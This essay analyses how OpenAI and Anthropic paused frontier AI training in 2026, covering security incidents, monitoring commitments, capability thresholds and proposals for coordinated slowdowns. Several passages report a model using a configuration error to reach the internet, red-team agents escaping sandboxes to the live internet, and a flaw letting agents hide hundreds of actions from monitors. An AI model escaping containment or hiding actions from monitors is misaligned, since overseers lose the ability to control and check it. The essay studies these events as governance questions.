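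The clearest case of a threshold stopping work was OpenAI's partial halt, announced on August 7. The company moved safety research on Astra to its new, more secure systems first.

The causes of the longer August pauses are harder to separate. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cites the Hugging Face incident, Astra's possible Critical rating, and rapid progress in the company's internal research. OpenAI held back its largest run while it used smaller ones to test its safeguards and gather evidence that its models were behaving as intended. *Path to Astra* reports that OpenAI restarted the large run on August 28. Six days later, the company began releasing Astra, so the delay had not stopped it from competing.

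Anthropic reported on August 31 that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments. Its policy has no cybersecurity threshold, so the breaches during its own tests are a more likely cause than a crossed threshold.

In September, OpenAI stopped training its most capable models after one of them used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. The company then had teams of agents attack its research systems. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the agents found previously unknown software flaws that let them leave their sandboxes, move between systems and reach the live internet. OpenAI fixed the problems and resumed training on October 1, after an 11-day pause.

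The pause therefore led to real repairs, but OpenAI decided for itself when they were good enough. It disclosed the restart on October 23, more than three weeks after resuming. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research had just published the results of a pilot review from earlier in the year, which found several more weaknesses. One could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI said it had since fixed the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified this.

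Anthropic's delay in November was different because it was planned. The company postponed pre-training, the first stage in which a model learns from large amounts of data, by at least six weeks. Mathur reports that Amodei said no incident or credible concern about one had prompted the decision. He wanted to protect the model's weights better and raise the standard of alignment before training began. The company moved more than 100 additional employees to safety and security work, and had already fixed over 18,000 security issues in its own systems.

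The announcement came 20 days after Anthropic declared that it had met its automated R&D threshold. Its policy didn't require a delay at that point, and Amodei presented the delay as a step towards a higher standard. HuffPost Greece's *Anthropic* (2026) adds that the company may extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January. Scripps News also reports a pause in the general release of new advanced models, while Mathur describes only the delay in training.

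Anthropic's shares rose on news of the delay, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026). HuffPost Greece, citing the Financial Times, puts the rise at 8%. This is some evidence against Karnofsky's fear that a pause would mainly help rivals raise money. But share prices move for many reasons, and a six-week delay by a company that had just gone public is a weak test of how investors would react to a year without a new model.

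Karnofsky's prediction has held up if "significantly" means months, since none of the eight cases is known to have stopped a leading company's whole programme for that long. But his argument was about commitments to pause, and these cases show how much companies can do without such a commitment. Most of the stops followed something a model had done. A company needs much less argument to act on a break-in than on a disputed test score, but relying on such incidents means the harmful behaviour has to happen first.

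OpenAI has since made this kind of response routine. If its monitoring system flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. This is an if-then commitment like those in the early scaling policies, but it is triggered by a model's behaviour instead of its capability, and the default is to pause when in doubt. Each pause applies only to particular runs, so it disrupts far less work than halting a company's research.

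However, OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computation it uses to run the monitored models, and says that its stricter security has caused costly delays to its research. A two-week pause in training, by comparison, takes up about 4% of a year. The two figures measure different things, but they suggest that lasting safeguards may burden a company more than the brief pauses that make the news.

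### Slowing down together

If a company that pauses alone can delay a capability only by the length of its lead, companies that want more time have to involve their rivals. In September, Amodei proposed three steps: giving outside evaluators employee-like access inside AI companies, having industry and democratic governments jointly control the pace of AI, and coordinating with China on safety while keeping American controls on chip exports.

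The first step had advanced furthest by late November. Amodei reports that Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators and that the voluntary White House accord of September recommended similar measures. OpenAI later made the same commitment. Mowshowitz praises both companies but thinks neither has given evaluators the full access it promised, partly to protect trade secrets. On the third step, the United States and China had agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents, which could help each side learn of a danger but doesn't limit how fast either develops AI.

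Capability thresholds play little part in the first step. Evaluators with good access could notice poor security or a worrying change in a model's behaviour even if no threshold covered it. They could also check whether a company had missed a threshold crossing or described one misleadingly. They would still need authority to stop the work, or a regulator willing to act on what they found.

Amodei's November essay goes further towards that. Mathur reports that his outline for legislation would require companies to assess their alignment, monitoring and security before they train a new frontier model or use it internally. Regulators could block training, internal use or commercial release if they judged the risk unacceptable, and capability would be one part of the evidence for that judgement. Companies that have signed the European Union's Code of Practice already face a weaker form of this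 rule. They have agreed to proceed with a model only if they determine that its systemic risks are acceptable, but they largely write the criteria themselves.

The outline also includes speed limits on recursive self-improvement. Anthropic has already adopted a small one. It will wait 14 days before using a newly trained model in research on future models, according to Scripps News. If all research stopped during the wait, a company that produced a new generation every 120 days would take 134 days, and progress would slow by about 10%. A company that produced one every 28 days, as in OpenAI's example of Critical self-improvement, would take 42 days, and progress would slow by a third. The real effect would be smaller, because staff could keep using the previous model in the meantime. Still, a fixed wait has a greater effect as research gets faster, and it applies without anyone having to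 decide whether a model has crossed a threshold.

InfoCity's *Anthropic поставил на паузу обучение новой модели Claude из-за риска бесконтрольного саморазвития* (2026) reports that Amodei also wants the law to require pauses of 60 to 90 days between generations. If this is accurate, the pause would be at least twice as long as the whole cycle in OpenAI's example and would do much more than a 14-day wait to keep research from outpacing safety work.

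Anthropic was still working out how to combine limits on the speed of development with its thresholds. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) describes a company roadmap of October 19, in which Anthropic acknowledges that rules against deploying dangerous models may also need to cover how fast models are developed. The company plans to have a framework for this by January 15, 2027.

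OpenAI's leaders, Altman and Brockman, give thresholds a larger role by proposing capability limits that all companies would share. This could solve the problem of stopping alone, because the first company to reach the limit could stop without leaving the others free to pass it. But the old difficulties would return on a larger scale, since companies would have to agree on a measure, test one another's models honestly and accept somebody's decision about whether the safeguards were good enough.

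None of these proposals is for a general halt. Amodei considers a halt infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first. Mowshowitz wants him to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that included every relevant country and company. His answer would separate his worry about rivals from his belief that AI's benefits justify continuing. Amodei does promise that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely, but Mowshowitz finds no explanation of how the company would discover this.
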